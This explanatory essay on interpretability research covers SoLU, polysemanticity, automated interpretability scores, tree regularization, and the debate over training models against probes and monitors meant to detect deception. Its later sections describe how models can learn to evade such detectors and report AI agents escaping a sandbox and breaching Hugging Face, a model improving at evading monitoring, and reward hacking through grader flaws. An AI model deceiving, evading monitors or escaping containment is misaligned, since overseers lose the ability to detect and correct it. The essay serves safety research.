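Two years later, Anthropic tried to make the neurons of language models more readable by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one they call SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's value by its share of a softmax. The softmax is the conversion that attention heads use, in which *e* to the power of each number is divided by the total. Large values keep most of their size, while patterns spread over many neurons shrink:

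- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0).
- (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06).

The SoLU activation function should encourage the network to give each feature its own neuron. The neurons did become much more interpretable, but performance dropped to that of an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after the SoLU, and performance recovered almost completely. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, the remaining difference in performance was equivalent to changing the model's size by no more than 5%.

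They came to suspect that the constraint was partly undone by the LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. In the second pattern above, the average is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the LayerNorm turns the pattern back into (1, −1, 1, −1). With 1,000 neurons instead of four, SoLU would shrink every activation in such a pattern to less than 0.002, and the LayerNorm would still restore it. Researchers examine the activations before the LayerNorm, where the pattern looks negligible, but the rest of the network receives it at full strength. Features stored this way would be harder to find than they would be in an ordinary model.

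To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They judged 60 neurons from each model, spending one or two minutes on each, and called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, or about 20 neurons to 25, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer than two minutes to understand.

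The improvement was still useful. In early layers, where the researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models, they now found neurons that respond to the word "die" only in German, only in Dutch or only in Afrikaans. But they later added a caveat to the paper that examples of strong activation show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. They had hoped these examples would also indicate whether the neuron has one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least once someone optimises for readable strong activations, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

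### Why sparse activations can still have several meanings

Anthropic's researchers next tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This stopped features from overlapping, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a small example.

Suppose each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and that feature determines the next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 if the model gives that token a probability of 1, ln 2 if it splits the probability evenly between that token and one other, and ln 3 if it splits the probability evenly among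 that token and two others.

| | On for A only | On for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the neuron is on | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Loss when the neuron is off | ln 3 = 1.10 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Average squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The neuron that responds only to A is off three-quarters of the time, which gives an average loss of ¾ × 1.10, or 0.82. The polysemantic neuron does better because it always narrows the choice to two tokens. Training therefore favours it, even though superposition is impossible with a single neuron that is either on or off.

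The last row shows that the result depends on the loss. With squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, the two neurons do equally well, so training doesn't favour the polysemantic one. SAEs use squared error when they reconstruct activations, but language models train on cross-entropy. Bricken and colleagues had first expected that training for monosemantic neurons would work but make performance much worse. They concluded that it was "fundamentally non-viable" and turned to SAEs.

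That conclusion now looks too strong. With four neurons instead of one, the model could give each feature its own neuron and predict every token with certainty, so the argument applies only when useful features outnumber neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained their activation-sparse model on cross-entropy, and most of its neurons seem to have one meaning. But it had 8,192 neurons per layer, and they trained it only on simple children's stories. General text contains far more features, so by Bricken and colleagues' argument, neurons in such models should become more polysemantic as the text becomes more varied, unless the layers grow to match. Someone could test this by training the same architecture on increasingly varied text.

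### Scores based on automatic descriptions

The evidence that Korznikov and colleagues' neurons each have one meaning comes partly from their AutoInterp score of 0.866. Half of the texts in that test activate the neuron, and among those, texts that activate it more strongly are more likely to be included.

This can hide a lot of polysemanticity. Suppose a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens about loud noises and an activation of 1 on 400 unrelated tokens. "Loud noises" describes only a fifth of the tokens that activate it. But those tokens supply 1,000 of the 1,400 total activation, so they make up about 71% of the active examples in the test. If the description is right about those and all the inactive examples, the neuron scores 0.86.

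Bricken and colleagues measured such a difference in a real SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. The weak activations affect the model's predictions less, so there is some reason to ignore them, and the feature is still far more specific than any neuron they found. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 neurons by hand, but an AutoInterp score of 0.866 doesn't mean the descriptions cover 87% of what the neurons do.

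In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the more basic question of whether such scores depend on the model having learned anything. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their trained weights with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. They then trained SAEs on the activations of the trained and random versions and asked a language model to describe 100 features from each SAE.

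To score a description, the software marked tokens in a text, and the language model used the description to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. The scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word entered the network as new random noise. This control scored close to chance, so the test can give low scores to features that have no consistent meaning.

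The descriptions of the random networks' features can be correct. A random transformer still receives the same embedding each time a word appears, and random layers preserve much of that information. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active only on the word "seven", and "the word seven" correctly describes it. The score shows that someone can describe the feature, but not that training produced it or that the model uses it to predict anything.

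Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would distinguish trained models from random ones. They calculated each feature's entropy, which measures how evenly its activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "seven" has zero entropy, while a feature for "text about money" has high entropy because it responds to many words. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but tended to stay low in the random ones.

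Entropy alone would make a poor target, because the control with random noise also had consistently high entropy. A feature that responds to everything would have high entropy too. Entropy is more useful when combined with AutoInterp, since a feature that is active on many different words and still has an accurate description must capture something those words have in common.

### Training a network to resemble a decision tree

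The most favourable evidence comes from methods that train a model to agree with a simple explanation of its own behaviour. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, trained networks whose predictions a small decision tree can imitate. They wanted a doctor to be able to follow the tree by hand and reach the same prediction in reasonable time.

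Training repeatedly fits a decision tree to the network's own predictions and counts the decision nodes each example passes through. If one patient's data passes through three nodes and another's through five, the average path length is 4, and this average is the penalty. Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly because fitting a tree isn't differentiable, so a second, small network learns to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and training uses the estimate.

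The method worked very well on an artificial task in which the network had to produce a 1 only when one particular input was on and a hidden process was in its first state. Under a strong penalty, the tree recovered this rule. With random restarts, 7 of 10 runs produced trees with exactly the same structure, and the other three were similar. Networks with an L1 or L2 penalty (L2 adds up the squared weights) needed an average path length of more than 25 to predict as well as the tree-penalised network did at 10.

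Wu and colleagues also trained networks on records of patients with sepsis or HIV. Among networks that small trees could imitate, those trained with the tree penalty predicted outcomes better than those trained with L1 or L2. They were also more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data, which is a reason to use a network at all. But these accuracy results are for the network, not for the tree that people read to understand it.

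The network and its tree agreed on 81–93% of test examples, depending on the outcome. When they disagree, the tree is wrong about what the network did. A sepsis specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital puzzled him because it assigned some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues treat this as a useful clue about how unrecorded variables affected the network. It may be, but agreement was lowest for this outcome, at 81%, so the network might not follow the tree's strange rule.

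High agreement is also weak evidence when the network gives one answer most of the time. In the tree for deaths within 90 days, the network gave one answer for about 94% of the training examples. A rule that always gave that answer would agree with the network on 94% of those examples and explain nothing. The measured agreement for this outcome was 88%, but on different patients, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

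Another weakness of the penalty is that it counts the tree's questions but not its mistakes. In the medical experiments, every final branch of the tree had to cover at least 1,000 training examples, about 1% of the sepsis data. If a network behaves strangely on a smaller group, the tree can't give that group its own branch, so the behaviour adds nothing to the path length. It would show up only as slightly lower agreement between the tree and the network. This may be acceptable to a doctor who wants the general logic, but a developer who wants to rule out rare, dangerous behaviour needs the information the tree leaves out.

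Even so, the evidence for tree regularisation is stronger than for most of the earlier cases. Wu and colleagues used path length both as the penalty and as their measure of simplicity, so a good score on that measure proves little by itself. But they also checked the trees against a rule known to be true, the network's predictions on new examples, and a specialist's judgement, none of which was part of the penalty.

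### Training for accurate local explanations

Many explanation tools describe a model only near one input. For a loan application with a score of 0.60, such a tool might report that each extra £1,000 of income raises the score by 0.02. This explanation has high fidelity if raising income by £1,000 changes the score to 0.62, but it is misleading if the score falls to 0.55. In an ordinary network, the score may change so irregularly that no simple explanation describes it accurately.

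*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty for this kind of mismatch to the training loss, so the network learns to behave in a way that simple local explanations can describe. Explanations became considerably more accurate, and also more stable, meaning that similar inputs received similar explanations. The networks became slightly more accurate too, making this one of the few cases in which better explanations did not reduce performance. Plumb and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the benefits extend to inputs the network hasn't seen.

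A network could reach perfect fidelity by giving every applicant the same score, since the explanation "nothing you change makes any difference" would then be true. The task loss rules this out. High fidelity on new inputs is also hard to fake, because the measure compares an explanation's prediction with what the model does. Someone who relies on a correct prediction has learned something true about the model's behaviour.

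The full version of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) tested whether this helps people. Participants used the explanations to change a model's inputs until its output reached a target, and overall the specially trained model's explanations were more useful to them. Those who preferred that model mostly said the changes it predicted matched the actual ones. A few preferred the ordinary model because they found the target easier to hit. The paper suggests they were lucky, since that model's output sometimes jumped unexpectedly into the target range. Even a test with people can apparently measure something other than understanding if the task is easy to complete by accident.

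The method makes a network's behaviour more predictable without explaining its internals. A lender could learn how income affects a decision, but not whether the network uses income directly or as a proxy for something else. This is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it doesn't help with the questions researchers hope to answer with circuits, such as whether the model would behave differently in an untested situation.

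### Which measures resist optimisation

L1, circuit size, path length and selectivity all describe the form of a model or of an explanation. A model can have the right form for many reasons, so an optimiser can usually produce that form without improving anyone's understanding. Counts are safer than magnitudes because rescaling doesn't affect them, but the nonsense circuit shows that a search can also produce small counts without improving understanding.

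Measures that test predictions are harder to satisfy by accident, provided that the optimiser doesn't choose the test cases. In the replication, sentences with matching genders exposed the wrong circuits because those sentences weren't used in pruning. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence about SAE features in a similar way. Selected examples that activate a feature are weak evidence for its label. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts the feature's activation on new examples, and stronger still if these include near misses. For a feature labelled "loud noises", a passage about a quiet noise is a much stronger test than a passage about tax law.

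Any score is more informative when compared with a baseline where there is nothing to find. Researchers can get such a baseline by pruning for a nonsense task, describing the features of a random network, or always predicting the most common answer. If the pronoun circuit has 10 nodes and the nonsense circuit has 30, the difference is better evidence than the 10 alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that random versions of the model and random versions of the SAE test different things, so researchers need both.

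A measure is no longer an independent check on a model once developers train on it. *MonoLoss* (2026) takes a score that researchers had used to judge whether SAE features have one meaning and adds it to the SAE's training loss. This may well produce better features, but a high score can no longer confirm that it has. Training on a prediction test with a fixed list of interventions would create the same problem, because the model would only have to behave as predicted on that list. Developers who optimise for such a test would have to keep generating new cases, as the proposed opposing algorithm does for circuits.

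Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure how well an SAE was working, as the test loss does for ordinary models. They first tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data, but it didn't generally match their own judgement of how interpretable the features were. They ended up combining inspection by hand, the number of features in use and how often they were active, the reconstruction error, and experiments on toy models with known features. Checks like these are too slow or too subjective to use as a penalty at every training step, but developers can still use them to test whether a penalty had the intended effect.

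## Whether training on interpretability tools spoils them as tests

Developers most need an independent check when they can't observe a behaviour directly. They can count a model's false answers, but a model that deceives people only when the deception is likely to succeed may look honest in every ordinary test. A detector that reads the model's activations might still reveal the deception, so many researchers want to keep such detectors out of training.

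### Why a held-out detector gives stronger evidence

Suppose a developer has a probe that raises an alarm when a model's activations look deceptive, and a model passes if there is no alarm. How reassuring a pass is depends on how much more often honest models pass than deceptive ones:

strength of a pass = share of honest models that pass ÷ share of deceptive models that pass

The second share is the detector's miss rate. According to the held-out-test argument, training on a detector tends to raise its miss rate, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of honesty. Models trained against a monitor can learn to pass it without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect.

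In a hypothetical example, a developer trains 1,000 models, of which 200 turn out deceptive. The detector misses 10% of the deceptive models if the developer uses it only for testing, and 60% if the developer trains on it. In both cases, 90% of the honest models pass.

| | Deceptive models | Deceptive models that pass | Honest models that pass | Deceptive share of passing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
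| Detector kept for testing | 200 | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Trained on detector, as much deception as before | 200 | 120 | 720 | 14.3% |
| Trained on detector, less deception | 50 | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a model is honest by 9 if the detector was not used in training, but by only 1.5 if it was. Even if training on the detector makes 150 of the 200 deceptive models honest, a model that passes is slightly more likely to be deceptive than if the developer had kept the detector for testing. Training would have to leave fewer than 40 deceptive models to make a passing model less likely to be deceptive.

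The developer also wouldn't know how much deception remained. Alarms would fall from 260 to 160 if the training didn't reduce deception and to 115 if it did, so both outcomes would look like progress. Only a separate check on the models' behaviour could distinguish them. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* describes the same dilemma for scheming, in which a model conceals its real aims. Training on the monitor may improve behaviour in general, but it may also select for scheming that is harder to detect.

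Developers who keep a detector for testing still use it to decide which models to release. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this has a different effect from training on the detector, and isn't just a slower way of doing the same thing. In the post's example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, half of the models that pass will be aligned, because aligned models that pass (10% × 90%) are as common as misaligned models that pass (90% × 10%). If the developer instead penalises models for failing, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, the post's best guess is that only about 10% of passing models will be aligned.

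Discarding the models that fail is expensive. Only 18% pass in this example, so the developer would need five or six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. The method also needs alignment ideas that don't all fail together. If only 1% of models were aligned and they passed just twice as often as the rest, a pass would raise the chance of alignment to only about 2%.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, so developers can't keep every such measure out of training and must choose which to train on and which to hold in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively recommends being more open to training on such measures, while accepting that this partly optimises for misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

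### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a plan to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. Goodfire calls this intentional design. At present, developers mostly train a model, look at the result, change the data and try again.

In the essay's example, somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate, and ordinary training on the text would teach the model both. To predict what the model would learn, Goodfire compares the gradient in the residual stream with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For each feature, it calculates the inner product of the feature's direction with the gradient, multiplies this by the feature's activation and averages over the text. The inner product is large when the direction and the gradient point the same way. Suppose that throughout the text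 an arithmetic feature has an inner product of 0.3 and an activation of 2, while a pirate feature has an inner product of 0.2 and an activation of 5. Their scores are 0.6 and 1.0, so training on the text would affect the pirate feature more. A language model could read the features' labels and decide which changes to keep.

Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because training still rewards pirate speech and the model learns it another way. Goodfire therefore tries not to "fight backprop" (backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient). It looks for methods that change what training favours, instead of blocking one way for the model to learn the unwanted behaviour.

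In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath illustrates the principle with inoculation prompting, a method that needs no interpretability tool. Suppose a model can earn rewards by exploiting flaws in a programming exercise. If its instructions seem to forbid this but training rewards it anyway, the model learns to ignore instructions. The same reward doesn't teach that lesson if the prompt says that exploiting flaws is acceptable in this exercise.

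### What Goodfire did about hallucinations

For its work on hallucinations, Goodfire began with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, and a dataset of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each one as supported or not. Goodfire then trained one probe to locate claims and another to estimate from the activations whether each claim was false.

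When the second probe flags a claim, the model can keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, which Goodfire trained to imitate Gemini's grades, score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, so an off-topic correction gets a low reward. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Goodfire estimates that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

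During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, rather than those of the learning model, as the copy processes the learning model's text. The learning model can therefore earn a higher reward only by writing different text. It also receives the reward as a single number, without a gradient showing how to change its activations to increase it.

The 58% reduction in hallucinations has three parts. The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Corrections that directly fix or retract claims account for another 13. The other 35 come from leaving corrections in the text while the model continues writing, which seems to make it more careful. Much of the reduction doesn't depend on the reward, since the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it used the same monitoring and inserted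 its own corrections.

The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't improve by avoiding them. Its benchmark scores stayed close to the original's, although its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

Goodfire then checked whether training had damaged the reward probes. It generated 32 candidate corrections for each suspected hallucination and used the probes to choose the best one. The chosen corrections succeeded about as often when the probes were run on the trained model's activations as when they were run on the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but Goodfire ran the comparison with only one random seed, and the comparison measures how well the probes rank corrections, not how often a detector misses a problem.

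The probes that detect hallucinations are closer to a safety test. When Goodfire ran them on the trained model and kept corrections out of the text, 88% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, but they caught only 61% of all hallucinations. These figures don't show whether training raised the miss rate, because they aren't directly comparable with the results from before training, when Goodfire tested each probe separately on claims that Gemini had already located. Goodfire also never trained the model directly on these probes' output, so even an unchanged miss rate wouldn't show that detectors still work after a model is trained on their output.

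Goodfire could check whether the behaviour had really improved by having Gemini look up the facts. The same grading system supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so Goodfire also audited samples by hand. A developer who trained a model to satisfy a deception probe would usually have no comparable source of correct answers.

Goodfire's founders accept that the result doesn't settle the question. McGrath said on The Cognitive Revolution that nobody should yet use these methods to train the most capable models. He would first want evidence that people could audit the resulting model at least as well as before. That evidence could come from auditing games, in which researchers try to find a flaw that others deliberately put into a model. His co-founder Dan Balsam wouldn't currently recommend using the methods to make a model less deceptive, and thinks there may be problems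 for which developers should never use them.

### The critics' rule

Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", a name from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Under his rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on what a tool shows about that process. Developers need the tool to detect misbehavior, and he expects it to stop working for that purpose if they train on its results.

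Goodfire's frozen probe is a borderline case because it is an interpretability tool, but it examines a different model that is reading the trained model's output. Developers already do something similar with reward models, which are language models that score answers. One participant in the debate points out that a reward model is essentially a probe on the last layer of a network, and that training with reward models doesn't seem to have ruined interpretability. The critics' rule applies much more clearly to a probe that reads the activations of the model being trained.

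Nanda, who defends research on these methods, thinks the rule is inconsistent. All training rewards an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations. Whether training on activations does damage is an empirical question.

A critic replies that if training on behaviour teaches a model to hide something, researchers can still examine its written reasoning or its activations, but if training on activations does so, they may have nothing left to examine. The critic also expects developers to use a profitable method unless somebody has already shown that it causes concealment, and thinks developers should instead have to show that it doesn't.

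Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools. Even if training spoils one probe, other tools might still work, such as a more complex probe, a probe for another concept, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The critic's argument is therefore strongest if tools tend to fail together.

### Nanda's distinctions

Nanda considers some ways of training on internals much riskier than others, depending partly on whether the probe stays fixed. Developers can fit a probe once and freeze it, or refit it regularly, perhaps every 100 training steps, to keep up with changes in the model. Refitting would probably make the training more effective, but it also rewards the model for having activations that no newly fitted probe can read. After training on a frozen probe, researchers can probably still fit a new one that works.

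Another researcher doubts that refitting is necessarily worse. If training has changed the activations in a way that a new probe can still read, the next round of training may do the same. Nanda replies that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on whether the model can be probed at all. Neither has conclusive evidence.

How developers use the probe's output in training also matters. They can let gradients pass through the probe, which show how to change each activation to lower the penalty. Or they can use the output only as a reward, which measures how well the model did but doesn't show which activations to change. Nanda worries less about the reward, though he doesn't know how much harder it is for training to break the probe this way. Goodfire takes the same view, and McGrath calls sending gradients through a probe an "extremely bad idea".

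At least one critic guesses the opposite, that rewards would do more damage to the tools kept for testing. Gradients through one probe might spoil only that probe, while a reward might teach the model something more general that defeats other probes too. Goodfire's use of a frozen copy doesn't rule this out, because its check used the same probes that had supplied the reward.

Nanda also considers whether the model has an easy alternative to defeating the probe. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss, so if the model can do equally well on a task by behaving as intended, the probe only has to make the unwanted solution harder than the intended one. The probe has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by defeating it.

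Suppose a model can earn full reward on a set of programming exercises either by solving them properly or by exploiting a flaw in the grader. A modest penalty based on a probe may be enough to make the proper solution more attractive. If the exercises are impossible and only the exploit earns a reward, the same penalty conflicts with that reward, and training puts strong pressure on the model to evade the probe. This would explain why Goodfire's method might work for hallucinations, since a model can score well on the probe by correcting a claim or admitting uncertainty.

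The purpose of the training also matters. Nanda would worry little about using a model's internals to train it to adapt to a user's language or write tidier code. He worries more about using them to make a model safe, because that could damage the tools researchers need to detect deception. Training a model not to exploit flaws in its training tasks falls in between, because it makes the model both safer and more useful. Another critic fears that developers will start with everyday problems like these and lose evidence of serious misalignment as a side effect.

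Nanda also argued that the research poses little immediate danger because developers would find it very inconvenient to add model internals to their training systems. Another participant estimated that the changes would take a few days at most. That estimate looks more plausible now that OpenAI monitors its training runs with activation probes, because connecting a probe's output to the reward takes less work when the probe is already running.

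### Byrnes's condition

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models but thinks a different kind of system might avoid the problem. His example is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Something in the brain must therefore turn a belief into a reward, which resembles training with an interpretability tool that reads a model's activations.

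Byrnes thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Suppose Anna believes her friend Ben is in pain. The belief makes her feel bad, which teaches her to want to help him. Feeling bad doesn't directly teach her to believe he is well, because her beliefs change in response to evidence. In a machine built this way, the tool would read the beliefs, but the reward it produced would update only the desires, so training wouldn't directly push the beliefs into a form the tool misreads.

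Current language models have no such separation, and the same weights can serve both purposes. One researcher suggests gradient routing, a method that lets a chosen training signal update only chosen parameters. Developers could then apply the interpretability reward only to parameters responsible for desires. But it isn't clear that such parameters exist, or that developers could create them without making the model less capable.

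Byrnes doesn't claim that the separation would be enough. He later added that a reward could still reinforce thoughts that arise by chance and that the tool misses. People, too, sometimes avoid thinking about suffering instead of helping. He thinks the approach is worth studying because it isn't obviously doomed, a weaker claim than Goodfire's hope that intentional design will become a central part of alignment.

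### Using different tools for training and testing

Goodfire suggests that developers could train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Training tools have to need little compute because they run at every step, so Goodfire would use SAEs, transcoders and similar methods for training. A test before release can take much longer, so Goodfire would reserve activation oracles for testing, along with AI agents that investigate a model using many tools.

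This works only if training on one tool does little to reduce the other's accuracy. In the example with 200 deceptive models, suppose the developer trains on the first detector and tests with a second one that also passes 90% of honest models. If the second detector still misses only 10% of deceptive models, 2.7% of the models that pass are deceptive, the same as if the developer had not trained on any detector. If training has raised the second detector's miss rate to 50%, 12.2% of the models that pass are deceptive, and the second detector has helped very little.

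Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent information. If training produces representations that violate one of these assumptions, all the tools that depend on it could fail together. Goodfire is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can detect a wider range of patterns, but it describes every proposed solution as hypothetical and in need of extensive testing.

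### Whether there is a reliable test to lose

The held-out-test argument holds only if the test is worth protecting, and Nanda doubts that interpretability tools are good enough yet. In early 2026 he wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in the reports it publishes with new models was still experimental, with no release decision depending on it.

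If 90% of honest models and 80% of deceptive models pass a test, a pass multiplies the odds of honesty by only about 1.1, so spoiling the test would lose very little. But critics mainly want to protect the better tests they hope to have later. Training a model on interpretability tools today wouldn't damage tests of future models, unless it made the method normal practice before anyone knew how to use it safely.

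Probes have since become more important in practice. *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (Business Today, October 2026) reported that OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Activation probes are the first layer of monitoring, other models then examine the reasoning and actions, and human responders handle the alerts. When OpenAI replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, the complete system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

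This weakens Nanda's doubt but doesn't remove it, because the published result doesn't show how much the probes contributed. Certifying a model also requires a more reliable probe than monitoring does. A probe that catches half of all dangerous episodes can be very useful alongside other checks, but the lack of an alarm would be a poor reason to release a model. Anthropic's post-hoc work on its Claude models supports a similar conclusion, since it found some concealed behaviour but couldn't rule out more.

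### The comparison with written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers, though researchers worry that changes in training could make the text less informative. Developers including OpenAI say they keep graders, the programs or models that assign rewards, from seeing the reasoning during reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training written reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal.

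Developers have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases. One technical error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, among other models. A separate error affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Anthropic also trained the earlier Opus 4 against its chain of thought, apparently because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid such training.

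This kind of accident is less likely with interpretability tools. Reasoning and answers are both text, so a grader can easily receive both by mistake, whereas a probe's output enters the reward only if somebody connects it. However, people can read written reasoning and may notice when it stops making sense, but they can't read activations without a tool. Nanda adds that agreeing to protect written reasoning was easier because the reasoning was so clearly useful.

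Even if graders never see a model's reasoning, training on its final answers can make that reasoning less informative, because the same model writes both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company measures, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that its newest model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Developers who train on internals would need to test their probes in a similar way, on models known to have the unwanted behaviour.

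### Sparsity and named concepts

Most of this debate concerns training that discourages a particular bad behaviour, which training for sparsity does not do. A deceptive model and an honest one with the same number of nonzero weights satisfy Gao and colleagues' constraint equally well, so the constraint creates no direct incentive for deception that a probe misses.

Sparsity could still raise or lower a probe's miss rate, because it changes how the model represents everything. Researchers could measure the effect by fitting new probes to sparse and dense models that have the same known flaw. This is worth measuring because Elhage and colleagues' SoLU models may have hidden some features while making others easier to read.

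The objection does apply to the sparsity measure, since a small circuit is weaker evidence of understanding once developers have optimised for small circuits. It would also apply if developers penalised a sparse model during training whenever an automated tool found a circuit for deception. Finding no such circuit would then be much less reassuring than if they had used the tool only after training.

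Whether training spoils a named concept as a test depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a concept library includes "deception". Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards activations that match the labels, which makes the concept a more accurate detector, at least for the kinds of text the labels cover. If developers instead penalise the model whenever "deception" is active, they reward a low activation whether or not the model is deceiving anyone, and the held-out-test argument applies in full.

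The concept could have a low loss on accurately labelled text and still be an unreliable test of the model's own honesty. A language model that labels text can recognise deception in a story about a swindler, but it may miss a convincing false statement by Steerling-8B, and such cases matter most for safety. Developers would have to test the concept on models known to deceive, and keep those tests out of training.

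Sparse models and models with named concepts can therefore remain useful for safety testing, provided that developers don't train on the test results. Developers may be tempted to, because if a "deception" concept becomes active during a safety test, the easiest response is to keep training the model until the concept stays inactive. The test would then no longer be a reliable check for deception.
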